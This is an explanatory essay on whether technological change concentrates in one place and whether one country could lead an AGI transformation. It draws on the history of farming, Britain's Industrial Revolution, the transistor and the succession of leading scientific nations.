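# Does rapid technological change concentrate in one place, and could one country lead a transformation?

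## What it means for technological change to be concentrated

Large technological changes have often started in a few places. Britain industrialised before any other country, the semiconductor industry grew up in one Californian valley, and most of the companies that build today's most capable AI models are based in or near San Francisco. Economists and historians study why this happens, how long the first place keeps its lead, and what everyone else gains. Researchers who study advanced AI now ask the same questions, because some of them expect AI to change the world economy as much as industrialisation did, and faster.

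In recent history, countries have doubled their economic output roughly every thirty years. Suppose a new technology cut the doubling time to three years, or to less than one. Would one country get the technology first, and would being first matter for long? Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which the country that leads in AI grows until it produces more than 99% of global output, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm.

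The technology in that scenario is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Some economists use the term more broadly. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as covering every task a human can perform, including manual work. The difference matters because a country could lead in AI that does intellectual work while most of the world's factories and workers remained elsewhere. Under either definition, AGI would be a general-purpose technology like electricity, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions.

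The frontier is the most advanced level a technology has reached anywhere at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge behind it, to other firms, places and countries. A country behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented, as Japan and later China did in the twentieth century. Economists call this catch-up growth. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over how fast a leader could advance the frontier and how fast the results would diffuse abroad.

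### Origin, use and gain

When people call a technology concentrated, they may mean its origin (who invents it and keeps improving it), its use (who adopts it), or the gain from it (whose income or power rises). The locus of a change is the place where it originates or from which people drive it. Most of the use, or most of the gain, may be elsewhere.

The transistor, the small electronic switch that all later computing depends on, is a good example. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first one in December 1947 at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Bell Labs then did a lot to help other firms make their own. Jack Morton, who led its semiconductor development, argued that AT&T would benefit from any advances outsiders made. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, more than a hundred people from 40 companies, each of which had paid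 $25,000 for a patent licence, came to a nine-day symposium in April 1952. Texas Instruments and Sony, both small firms then, sent people.

Sony brought out a transistor radio in August 1955, and other Japanese manufacturers followed. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Japan made 86 million transistors in 1959, twelve years after the transistor was invented, and passed the United States as the world's largest producer. But most of these were the older germanium type. American firms had spent the preceding years developing silicon transistors, which tolerate heat and high frequencies better, for military, aerospace and computer customers. So the country that made the most transistors in 1959 was not the one at the technological frontier.

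Who gained is harder to say. The 40 licence fees came to a million dollars, which is very little for the foundation of an industry. Such a small return seems to be typical. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that nearly all the benefit of technological advance in the American non-farm economy between 1948 and 2001 went to consumers rather than producers. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts the innovators' share at about 2.2% of the total. They captured around 7% at first, but that advantage wore away. The estimate compares firms with their customers, so it doesn't show how the gains were divided between countries. Many of those customers were American, so the United States may have kept a good part of what its innovators did not.

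Use also needs to be divided into arrival and intensity, because a technology can arrive in a country without many people there having it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured the two separately for 25 major technologies in 139 countries. Their method relies on diffusion curves having a similar shape across countries. For telephones, the curve plots the number of lines relative to the size of the economy each year, and its position differs between countries. A curve further to the right means that telephones arrived later, and a lower curve means that the country used fewer of them for the size of its economy once they had arrived.

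Technologies took 42 years on average to reach a country. Over two centuries that delay shrank most in poor countries, so on this measure they were catching up. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use a technology is wider for recent technologies than for old ones. Average income in the West also rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put the two trends in diffusion into a growth model, it reproduced about three quarters of that widening. They do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged, and something else, such as bad institutions, may cause both low use and low income. Still, anyone who counted only the countries that had each technology would have concluded that the world was becoming more equal.

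Forethought describes how the same split might look with AGI. In its example, American companies build AI systems that instruct workers in Germany on how to make robots with existing German machines. The technology originates in the US, but much of its use is in Germany. Who gains most depends on how much competition there is between suppliers. A single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, whereas several suppliers competing for German customers might leave most of it with the German firms that own the factories.

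### Share, lag and dispersion

A country's share is its part of a world total, such as patents, computing power or output. If the world has 200 machines of some advanced kind and 120 of them are in one country, that country's share is 60%. The figure depends heavily on what one counts. The same country could have 60% of the machines, 30% of the engineers who understand them and 10% of world income.

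Frontier lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it. If one country's best system first passes a test in January and another country's does so in August, the lag is seven months. Chinese AI models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Frontier lag differs from the adoption lag that Comin and Mestieri estimated, which compares what a country has in use with the best version in existence. A country might know how to build something but not have it in its factories.

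A country can have a large share of production while its rivals lag only slightly, or a small share while they lag by years. Suppose one country makes 80% of the world's batteries, but its rivals match each new model three months later. Another has only 2% of world manufacturing, but that includes a machine nobody else could copy in under ten years. If both countries stopped exporting, the second might do more lasting damage. The Dutch company ASML is a similar real case. It makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Forethought points out that a United States cut off from trade would have to rediscover ASML's progress before it could produce more chips.

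The size of the output gap that a given lag produces depends on how fast the economy grows. If two economies follow the same path, with one *L* years behind, and output doubles every *T* years, the leader's output is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's. With a doubling time of thirty years, a one-year lag makes the leader about 2% larger. With a doubling time of one year, the same lag makes it twice as large, and with a doubling time of one month, about 4,000 times as large. This is why a lead of a few months, which would have mattered little in the age of steam, worries some people who expect AGI to speed up growth. This calculation assumes that the lag stays at one year, but the faster the frontier moves, the more the follower must learn each month to keep the lag from growing.

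Dispersion describes how evenly an activity is spread across places. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) applied it to job advertisements in 917 American urban areas. They divided each area's share of all the jobs that mention a new technology by its share of all jobs. This "normalized share" is 1 where an area has as many such jobs as its size would suggest, and 5 where it has five times as many.

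Five towns of equal size are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Jobs in the new technology | Normalized shares | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each town | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 40% in one town, 15% in each of the others | 2, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5 |
| All in one town | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

A coefficient of zero always means a perfectly even spread, but the highest possible value rises with the number of places. It is 2 for five equal towns and would be about 30 for 917 equal ones, so two coefficients are comparable only if they cover the same set of places. The coefficient averaged 4.69 for the new technologies that Kalyani and colleagues studied, compared with 2.90 for people with a college degree. It measures how concentrated an activity is, but not which place is ahead. If two towns of equal size traded places, so that the one with all the jobs became the one with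 none, the coefficient would stay the same.

### Leading, pulling away and controlling the outcome

The claim that one place leads describes only a given moment, so the lead could disappear within the year. Sytsma calls an initial, time-limited lead a first-mover advantage.

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for one form of a widening lead, in which economic feedback makes the leader's advantage grow. Better AI leads to wider use, which brings in money and experience that go into making AI better still. Eventually, nothing the follower can feasibly do restores the balance in time to matter. The opposite case, in which competition and copying shrink the gap, is called convergence.

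Whether a lead is growing can depend on the unit used to measure it. If two economies with outputs of 100 and 50 both double, the difference between them grows from 50 to 100, but the ratio stays at two to one. If growth then speeds up, and the follower reaches each level of output a fixed number of years after the leader, the ratio widens even though the lag in years stays the same. People sometimes disagree about whether a leader is pulling away because they are measuring the same gap in different units.

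"One place controls the outcome" is a much stronger claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have this advantage without ever using it. Bostrom uses a separate term, singleton, for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might go on to create one. Sytsma similarly distinguishes the capacity to dominate economically from the political intent to do so.

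Evidence that a country leads is often treated as evidence that it could control the outcome, which is a much stronger claim. A list of which country built the best AI models each year supports the claim that a country leads. Showing that it is pulling away requires measurements of the gap at several dates and some reason to think the trend will last. Showing that it could control the outcome also requires ruling out the ways others might respond, which include copying, trading among themselves, forming alliances and using force. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention aside, so its argument is about whether one economy could outgrow the others, which might lead to control but would not by itself amount to it.

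Many parties can control a technology even if its development is concentrated in one place. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) observed that all the copies of an AI system together might be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still give no one a strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies. She added that this is how new technologies usually turn out. A country whose companies sell their best systems to anyone could be the clear center of the technology and still have little power over what buyers do with it.

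### Which evidence bears on the question

Only economic history lets us follow a transformation from its start to its long-run effects, and very few transformations have been on the scale in question. Counts of papers and patents cover many countries and long periods, but they mostly measure where ideas originate. Natural experiments, in which an outside event moves inventors or firms, can show whether proximity makes people more inventive, though usually in one field and over a few decades. Diffusion studies measure use directly, but for technologies that people had to build, buy and learn to operate, and AGI might spread quite differently. Formal models can be applied to a situation without precedent, but their results depend on the modeller's assumptions about, for instance, the speed of copying. Observations of present-day AI at least concern the right technology, but they span only a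 few years. Forecasts address the future directly, and the record of earlier forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust them. Sytsma complains that arguments about durable leads in AGI often set one intuition against another, with no shared way of telling a temporary lead from a self-reinforcing one. That is hard to avoid with the available evidence, because all the known outcomes come from technologies other than AGI.

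## Farming and the Industrial Revolution

Two economic transitions have changed how nearly everyone lives. Farming began to replace hunting and gathering about 12,000 years ago, and machine industry began to replace handwork in the eighteenth century. Groups that had never heard of one another took up farming on several continents, whereas every country that industrialised after Britain did so knowing what the British had done.

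### The many origins of farming

Domesticated plants and animals differ genetically from their wild ancestors because people have planted, harvested or bred them over many generations. Domesticated wheat, for example, holds its ripe seeds until someone threshes it, whereas wild wheat scatters them. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, mostly about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago or about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), uses a stricter list of seven: the Fertile Crescent in the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, north China, south China, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America.

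The first farmers appeared in the Fertile Crescent about 11,500 years ago. People in Mexico were domesticating maize by about 9,000 years ago, according to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*. *Unravelling domestication* (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025) dates the first genetic changes in northern Chinese millet to about 6,500 years ago and those in central Chinese rice to about 6,000 years ago. Matranga dates farming in eastern North America to about 4,500 years ago.

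To tell an independent origin from a borrowed one, archaeologists date the oldest remains that show signs of domestication, usually with radiocarbon dating. Geneticists compare the DNA of modern crops with that of wild plants from different areas. The closest match indicates where people first domesticated the crop, and the number of differences indicates roughly how long ago. Independent origins are clearest when people in two regions domesticated different species. Farmers in eastern North America domesticated little barley. *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication* explains that this is a different species from the barley of Eurasia.

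Counts of the independent origins of farming can be wrong for several reasons. In the 1920s the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov reasoned that a crop must have originated where it had the most varieties, so he proposed the area around Ethiopia as a possible origin of emmer wheat, barley and lentils. Gillis and colleagues note that later researchers disproved this. Crops also interbreed with wild relatives wherever farmers take them, which can make an imported crop look local. And people might have heard about farming from their neighbours and then tried it on a local plant, whose DNA would indicate a local origin even though the idea was borrowed. This could have inflated the count within Eurasia or within the Americas, but it is very unlikely to have happened across an ocean, so farming very likely had at least two independent origins.

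Within a single region, it is hard to find one place or people that started farming. Early farmers in central Anatolia, in modern Turkey, got 80–90% of their ancestry from local hunter-gatherers, according to *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, so local people seem to have taken up farming without much migration. *The genetics of an early Neolithic pastoralist from the Zagros, Iran* found that goat herders living in the mountains to the east at about that time were genetically distinct from the Anatolian farmers. The change to farming was also slow. Larson and colleagues report that wheat, barley and rice took 2,000 to 4,000 years to stop scattering their seeds.

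Humans had lived as hunter-gatherers for about 200,000 years before unconnected groups all started farming within about 7,000 years of each other, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Matranga suggests that more extreme seasons were the common cause. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit increased the seasonal swings in sunlight, and by 12,000 years ago the swings in the Northern Hemisphere were larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Food was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, so people had a reason to store it and to settle near their stores. Once settled, they could take up farming much more easily.

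Matranga's model compares a band that wanders with one that settles. Suppose the wanderers find 1.8 units of food in the hills in July and 0.4 in the valley in December. If they stayed in the hills and stored part of the summer's food, they would have 1 unit in both months. They eat more on average by wandering (1.1 units instead of 1), but they nearly starve every winter, so in the model they prefer to settle. This would explain why skeletons of the first farmers are shorter than those of hunter-gatherers but show fewer signs of interrupted growth in childhood.

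In Matranga's preferred estimate, an extra 8°C difference between summer and winter temperatures is associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier. Matranga also tested four predictions in each of the seven regions, such as that people stored food before they farmed, and the archaeological record supported 22 of the 28. But in Mexico, some farming came before settlement. Gillis and colleagues doubt that any single cause can explain the start of farming in places as different as tropical forests and high mountains. Whatever the cause, the timing suggests that many populations were close to inventing agriculture by then.

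### What the first farmers gained

Farming spread from the Fertile Crescent into Europe at about one kilometre a year, mostly through migration, as people from Anatolia replaced much of the existing population of mainland Europe. Farming, including the keeping of cattle and goats, had also reached the Nile by about 7,500 years ago, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*. Maize spread from Mexico to Central America by about 7,500 years ago and to South America about a thousand years later. It eventually reached eastern North America, where, as *The sleeping crops of eastern North America* describes, people already had crops of their own.

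Early farmers gained a great deal of land, and their descendants came to far outnumber those of the hunter-gatherers they displaced. But individual farmers may well have been worse off, since they seem to have eaten less and worked harder. The places where farming began did not keep their lead. Britain was the first country to industrialise, although farming reached it only about 6,000 years ago, more than 5,000 years after it started in the Fertile Crescent.

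The number of origins also depended on how slowly farming spread. At one kilometre a year it took thousands of years to cross a continent, and it could not cross an ocean, so people elsewhere had time to invent it independently. If news had travelled at the speed of a sailing ship, people in several of those places might have learned of farming from the Fertile Crescent before they invented it themselves. By the eighteenth century news did travel that fast, and a machine that worked in Lancashire could be running in France within a few years. One would therefore expect a single origin, even if several countries were capable of the invention.

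### Britain's head start

Three inventions are central to most accounts of the Industrial Revolution. The steam engine turned heat from coal into motion, at first to pump water out of mines. Richard Arkwright's water-powered machines let a mill spin cotton with few skilled workers. Coke, which is coal baked to drive off impurities, replaced charcoal for smelting iron. The table gives approximate dates for the first working examples, using modern borders for Belgium and the borders of the time for Germany.

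| | Steam engine | Mechanised cotton mill | Iron smelted with coke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1712 | 1771 | 1709 |
| Belgium | about 1720 | about 1800 | 1820s |
| France | by 1732 | 1780s | 1785 |
| Germany | 1785 (James Watt's improved type) | 1784 | 1796 |
| United States | 1755 | 1790 | 1830s |

Britain's lead ranges from about eight years to more than a century, measured by when a technology first arrived. The gap in use was much larger than some of these dates suggest. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that in the late 1780s Britain had about 20,000 spinning jennies, hand-powered machines that spun many threads at once, while France had 900. Britain had about 150 large mills of Arkwright's type and France had four. Britain mined an average of 17.7 million tonnes of coal a year between 1820 and 1824, compared with 1.1 million in France and 1.2 million in Germany, according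 to tables published by Fordham University.

The Swiss economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing output. These are some of the figures, in per cent, as given in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
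| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| France | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

By these estimates, Britain passed China in manufacturing only around 1860, a century and a half after Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine, and the United States had passed Britain by 1900. Bairoch counted handicrafts as manufacturing, so his totals include a woman spinning at home in Bengal as well as a mill in Manchester. In 1780, Britain's share of the world's mechanised cotton spinning alone must have been close to 100%.

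Britain's share of the world economy was always much smaller. Angus Maddison estimated its share of world GDP at 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820, 9.0% in 1870 and 8.2% in 1913. Even 9% is far below the 99% in Forethought's scenario, though Tom Davidson has used Britain's rise as an analogy for a country that pulls away from the rest. Britain had only about 2.5% of the world's people in 1870, and its economy grew slowly by modern standards. At 2% a year, roughly its rate in the early nineteenth century, output doubles every 35 years, and a fifty-year lead makes an economy only about 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise be.

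Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing per person suggest how many years ahead Britain was. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which warns that the data are "far from perfect", gives them as an index on which Britain in 1900 is 100. Britain reached 25 in 1830 and Germany in 1880. Straight lines drawn between Bairoch's dates put Belgium at 25 in the mid-1850s, the United States in the mid-1860s and France in the early 1870s. By 1913 Germany was about 35 years behind Britain instead of 50, but France had slipped from about 40 years behind to nearly 60, and Belgium had also lost a little ground. The United States, at 126, had overtaken Britain, at 115.

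All of these numbers are rough. Nobody counted Chinese or Indian manufacturing output in 1750, so historians infer it from uncertain population figures and guesses about how much cloth and ironware people used. Sources disagree even for 1913. Fordham's tables give Germany 17.7% of world industrial production, while Bairoch gave it about 15%. Errors of that size are far too small to explain the rise and fall of Britain's share, but the estimated date when Britain passed China could easily be wrong by decades.

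### Would another country have done it soon?

Historians disagree about whether Britain industrialized first because it had something that nobody else had or was only slightly ahead of several rivals. If it was only slightly ahead, its lead was partly luck, and the Industrial Revolution would have happened somewhere else a little later. Otherwise, the rest of the world might have waited much longer.

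Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that wages were unusually high in Britain and coal unusually cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning fuel were profitable there and almost nowhere else. He calculated that the annual return on buying a spinning jenny was nearly 40% in England, about 2.5% in France, and negative in India. On this view, the French were capable of inventing the jenny but had little financial reason to do so.

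The same argument explains why Britain's lead ended. Early steam engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, so they were worth using only where coal was nearly free. By the middle of the nineteenth century, British engineers had gradually cut this to less than five pounds, which made steam worth using in countries where coal was expensive. Without these improvements, other countries would have had to wait to adopt steam until their own wages rose or their fuel became cheaper, which could have taken generations.

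Critics have disputed the wage figures. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of hand spinners' earnings and found that most earned very little, which weakens the case that employers mechanised spinning to avoid paying high wages. If they are right, something other than high wages must explain why the jenny was profitable in England.

Joel Mokyr argues in *The Enlightened Economy* (2009) that the Industrial Revolution depended on "useful knowledge", meaning practical knowledge of how nature and machines behave, and on a culture that encouraged scholars and craftsmen to exchange it. Most of this was shared across Europe, where French chemists, Dutch instrument makers and Scottish professors read one another's work. Britain's own strengths were its many skilled mechanics, who could turn a drawing into a working machine, and a political system that rarely let people who lost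 out from an invention block it. This account suggests that Britain's lead was short and that, without Britain, France or Belgium could probably have industrialised some decades later. It gives no reason to expect the same of China or India, where Mokyr thinks the exchange of useful knowledge was weaker.

Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China, the lower Yangzi valley, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. (The title is now the usual name for the widening income gap between the West and the rest of the world.) Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England had coal close to its industry, while China's main deposits were hundreds of miles from the Yangzi. England could also draw on land in the Americas, much of it worked by enslaved people. Pomeranz estimates that replacing the American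 cotton Britain used in 1830 with wool would have required about 23 million acres of extra pasture, more than all of Britain's existing farmland.

If coal and colonies made the difference, Britain's early start owed a lot to geography and conquest, and it is unclear whether any other place would have escaped the land shortage soon. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li later estimated that the Yangzi region had fallen behind by the early eighteenth century, before coal or American cotton could have mattered much. Their estimates make it harder to accept that China was as close as Pomeranz thought.

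The three accounts agree more about Europe than about Asia. Belgium was perhaps the most likely country to have started the Industrial Revolution if Britain had not. It had coal, skilled workers and access to the same scientific literature as Britain, and it was the first country in continental Europe to industrialise. But Belgian industrialists used British machines and often British mechanics. Their success shows that Belgium could adopt the technology quickly once it existed, but it is weaker evidence that Belgium would have invented it.

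### How Britain tried to keep its lead

Parliament tried for more than a century to stop the technology from leaving. A law of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and a worker who ignored an official order to come home could lose the right to inherit property in Britain. In 1750 Parliament banned the export of tools for making woollen and silk cloth. It extended the ban to cotton and linen machinery in 1774 and to many tools for working iron in the 1780s.

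This was very hard to enforce because the most valuable knowledge was in people's heads. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English mill that used Arkwright's machines, sailed for America in 1789 without declaring his trade and rebuilt the machines from memory in Rhode Island the next year. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building textile machinery around 1799 in what is now Belgium, where his son John later ran one of Europe's largest ironworks. Lieven Bauwens, a tanner's son from Ghent, smuggled spinning machines out of Britain in pieces and hired British workers to run them. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the continent by 1825.

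British opinion was also divided. Mill owners wanted to keep machines from foreign competitors, but machine makers wanted to sell abroad. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824, began licensing some machinery exports the following year, and dropped the remaining restrictions in 1843. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy concluded that the controls had largely failed. They may have caused some delay, because smuggling a machine costs more than buying one, but other countries also adopted the machines decades after Britain for other reasons, including war, more expensive coal and a shortage of mechanics.

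Sytsma treats Britain as the standard example of a country whose lead shrank through imitation and diminishing returns despite efforts to protect it. But Germany and the United States, which took the technological lead from Britain late in the nineteenth century, were by then inventing as well as copying, particularly in chemicals, electricity and machine tools. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on how widely a country spreads engineering skills than on where inventions come from.

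### Do first movers gain less each time?

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to describe farming and industry as two instances of the same kind of event. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. The curve is made up of a few "modes", each with its own constant doubling time. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. It would double every 6.3 years once the transition to industry, which Hanson took to be still under way, was complete. Growth in each mode is more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

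In the simplest version of the model, world output is the sum of the modes' outputs. Mode *i* starts at some size *a* and doubles every *T* years, so after *t* years it contributes *a* × 2^(*t*/*T*). A fast-growing mode can therefore be too small to notice for a long time. Suppose 1% of the economy doubles every 15 years and the other 99% every 900 years. The small part takes about a century to equal the rest, and world growth looks nearly normal for most of that time. A transition could begin in one small country and stay almost invisible in world totals for decades, much as Britain's did before 1800.

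In 2008, Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a single AI project could take over the world. In a blog post from that debate, *Outside View of Singularity*, he argued that early adopters gained an advantage in every transition, but a smaller one each time. One reason he gives is that people have become better at sharing information. When a group cannot learn from its neighbours, a better way of life spreads mainly as those who have it displace those who don't, which is roughly what happened when Anatolian farmers moved into Europe. Industry, by contrast, spread to Belgium without British mill owners replacing the population. Another reason is that economies have become more dependent on one another, so a leader's growth also benefits its trading partners. Hanson's example is that Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more relative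 to outsiders.

Bairoch's figures support Hanson's example by 1900 but not by 1860. Between 1750 and 1860 Britain's manufacturing output grew nearly sevenfold relative to the rest of Europe's, while Europe's as a whole grew between four and five times relative to that of the world outside Europe, the United States and Japan. By 1900 Britain's gain on the rest of Europe had fallen to just under fivefold, and Europe's gain on those other countries had reached almost eighteenfold. Europe's later gains would have been little help to a French cotton spinner in 1820. In India, spinners and weavers lost most of their export trade.

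In a later post, *Flexible Law Wins*, he argued that the place where the technology originates has some advantage, but less than technologists assume. He expects it to matter more whether a place has the necessary inputs, strong demand, and laws it can change quickly. Britain before 1850 had most of these as well as the inventions, so its history can't show which mattered most.

### Isolated regions and the trouble with old data

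Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers a more general theory of where technology advances fastest. Discovering an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what any of them discovers, so technology should advance faster where more people are in contact with each other. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas.

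Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, near Tasmania, from Eurasia and Africa and from one another. This created a rough test of whether larger regions develop more technology, because all of these populations started as hunter-gatherers with broadly similar tools. When Europeans began to reconnect the regions around 1500, the larger ones had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa had ships, iron and firearms, and by Kremer's figures about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities and intensive farming but made little use of metal tools, and had about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australia had no farming by the usual definition and about 0.03 people per square kilometre. The few thousand Tasmanians had simpler tools than the mainland Australians and had stopped using some of their ancestors'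 tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before.

This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than population. Larson and colleagues report that in the early period people domesticated animals only in the Near East, and Australia had no wild cattle, sheep or goats to domesticate. Kremer's theory also does little to predict which country within a connected region will lead. If population alone decided this, the Industrial Revolution should have started in China, which had perhaps a quarter of the world's people in 1750, rather than in Britain, which had about 1%. The comparison does suggest that a leader usually draws on a large network of other people's ideas, as British inventors drew on Europe's.

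Kremer's feedback between people and ideas implies superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the growth rate as *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is the size of the world economy and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, the economy grows at a steady percentage. If *B* is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity in the equation at a definite date. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BCE, which gave a median date of 2047. Output can't become infinite, and Roodman takes this result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a similar fit for world population, which gave a date of 13 November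 2026.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind such curves and found most of it extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump would fit the data about as well. This problem also affects Hanson's series, which uses the same population estimates for the period after 10,000 BCE. It hardly affects the comparison of isolated regions, which does not depend on growth rates in 5000 BCE.

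Replying to the post, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 may be too noisy to use, because a 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the acceleration. But he thought that the better data since 1500 fit continuous acceleration more closely than Hanson's separate modes, and that a model with fewer adjustable numbers deserves more trust to begin with. Garfinkel answered that the figures remain poor well after 1500, and that forager, farming and industrial societies differ enough to make sudden changes in growth plausible.

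Economists disagree even about whether modern growth is exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence of the same pattern in the United States. If they are right, Hanson's assumption of a steady percentage growth rate within each mode is wrong for productivity, even in the period with the best records.

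If growth had been speeding up for millennia across a connected Eurasia, Britain was probably the first of several places to reach a threshold they were all approaching. If growth jumped suddenly, it is more plausible that something peculiar to Britain explains its lead. The data before 1500 are too poor to show which happened, and we can't rerun the Industrial Revolution without Britain to see where it would have started instead. Farming began separately in at least seven places by the usual count, but among people who could not hear of each other's discoveries for thousands of years. We have only these two transitions to generalise from, and the Industrial Revolution had a single origin.

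## Counting where science is done: the succession of leading countries

The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so we can't learn from it how often a leading country loses its place. The history of science offers a few more cases. In 1962 the Japanese historian Mitsutomo Yuasa argued that five countries in turn had been the world's scientific centre since the Renaissance. Yuasa took a list of major achievements, assigned each to a country, and calculated each country's share over time. A country counted as the centre for as long as its share was above 25%.

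| Country | Period as the centre | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1540–1610 | 70 years |
| Britain | 1660–1730 | 70 years |
| France | 1770–1830 | 60 years |
| Germany | 1810–1920 | 110 years |
| United States | from 1920 | |

The four completed periods average about 78 years. An American period of that length would have ended just before 2000, roughly when Yuasa expected it to.

According to these dates, France was the scientific centre while Britain was industrialising. So a country can lead in science without leading in the technology that changes the economy.

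### How far to trust the sequence

Yuasa's shares depend on who drew up the list. *Shifting of world's scientific center and scientists' social ages* (Zhao and Jiang, 1985) cites a 1956 Japanese chronology of science and technology and *Webster's Biographical Dictionary*, and Yuasa seems to have relied on the same two works. Their compilers had to decide, for example, whether Galileo's discoveries with the telescope counted as one entry or several. They probably also knew far more about European science than about Ottoman, Indian or Chinese science, so Italy's share in 1600 is really a share of European science.

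Assigning achievements to countries is also difficult. Italy and Germany became single states only in 1861 and 1871. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange came from Turin and did much of his best work in Berlin before moving to Paris, so he could count toward the total for Italy, Germany or France.

Early records are sparse as well. Liang, Feng and Wu revisited the question in 2000 with 4,087 records from two chronologies, according to *The Spatial-Temporal Transfer of Scientometrics Research Topics based on Citation Analysis*. Even if all of these dated from after 1540, they would average only about nine a year. In a decade with 20 entries, one more entry would lift a country with five past Yuasa's threshold.

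The 25% threshold is arbitrary, and it allows for three centres at once, or none. No country qualified between 1610 and 1660 or between 1730 and 1770, while France and Germany both qualified from 1810 to 1830. A much higher threshold might have left the world without a centre most of the time.

The result also depends on what counts as one place. *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science* (2009) reports that in the mid-2000s the European Union produced about 35% of the world's scientific papers and the United States about 30%. The world therefore had two centres if the EU counts as one place, but only one if each member country is counted separately.

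A different measure can also change the order. *A Century of Science* (2017) ranks institutions by how often their papers are cited, and places Harvard and Johns Hopkins in the top four for 1900–1924. Yuasa's centre was Germany for most of that period. Part of the disagreement may come from the database, if it covers English-language journals better than German ones. A country can also have the most famous universities without making the most discoveries.

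One way to avoid setting a threshold is to calculate a "centre of mass", the average location of all research. *Scaling Scientometrics* (2021) finds that by the twentieth century this point was moving away from Europe, erratically at first and then faster. Its speed has stayed about the same since the 1990s, although Japan, a more coordinated Europe and China have all influenced its position. However, the average location may be a place where nobody does research. If half of all papers came from Boston and half from Beijing, the midpoint would be near the North Pole.

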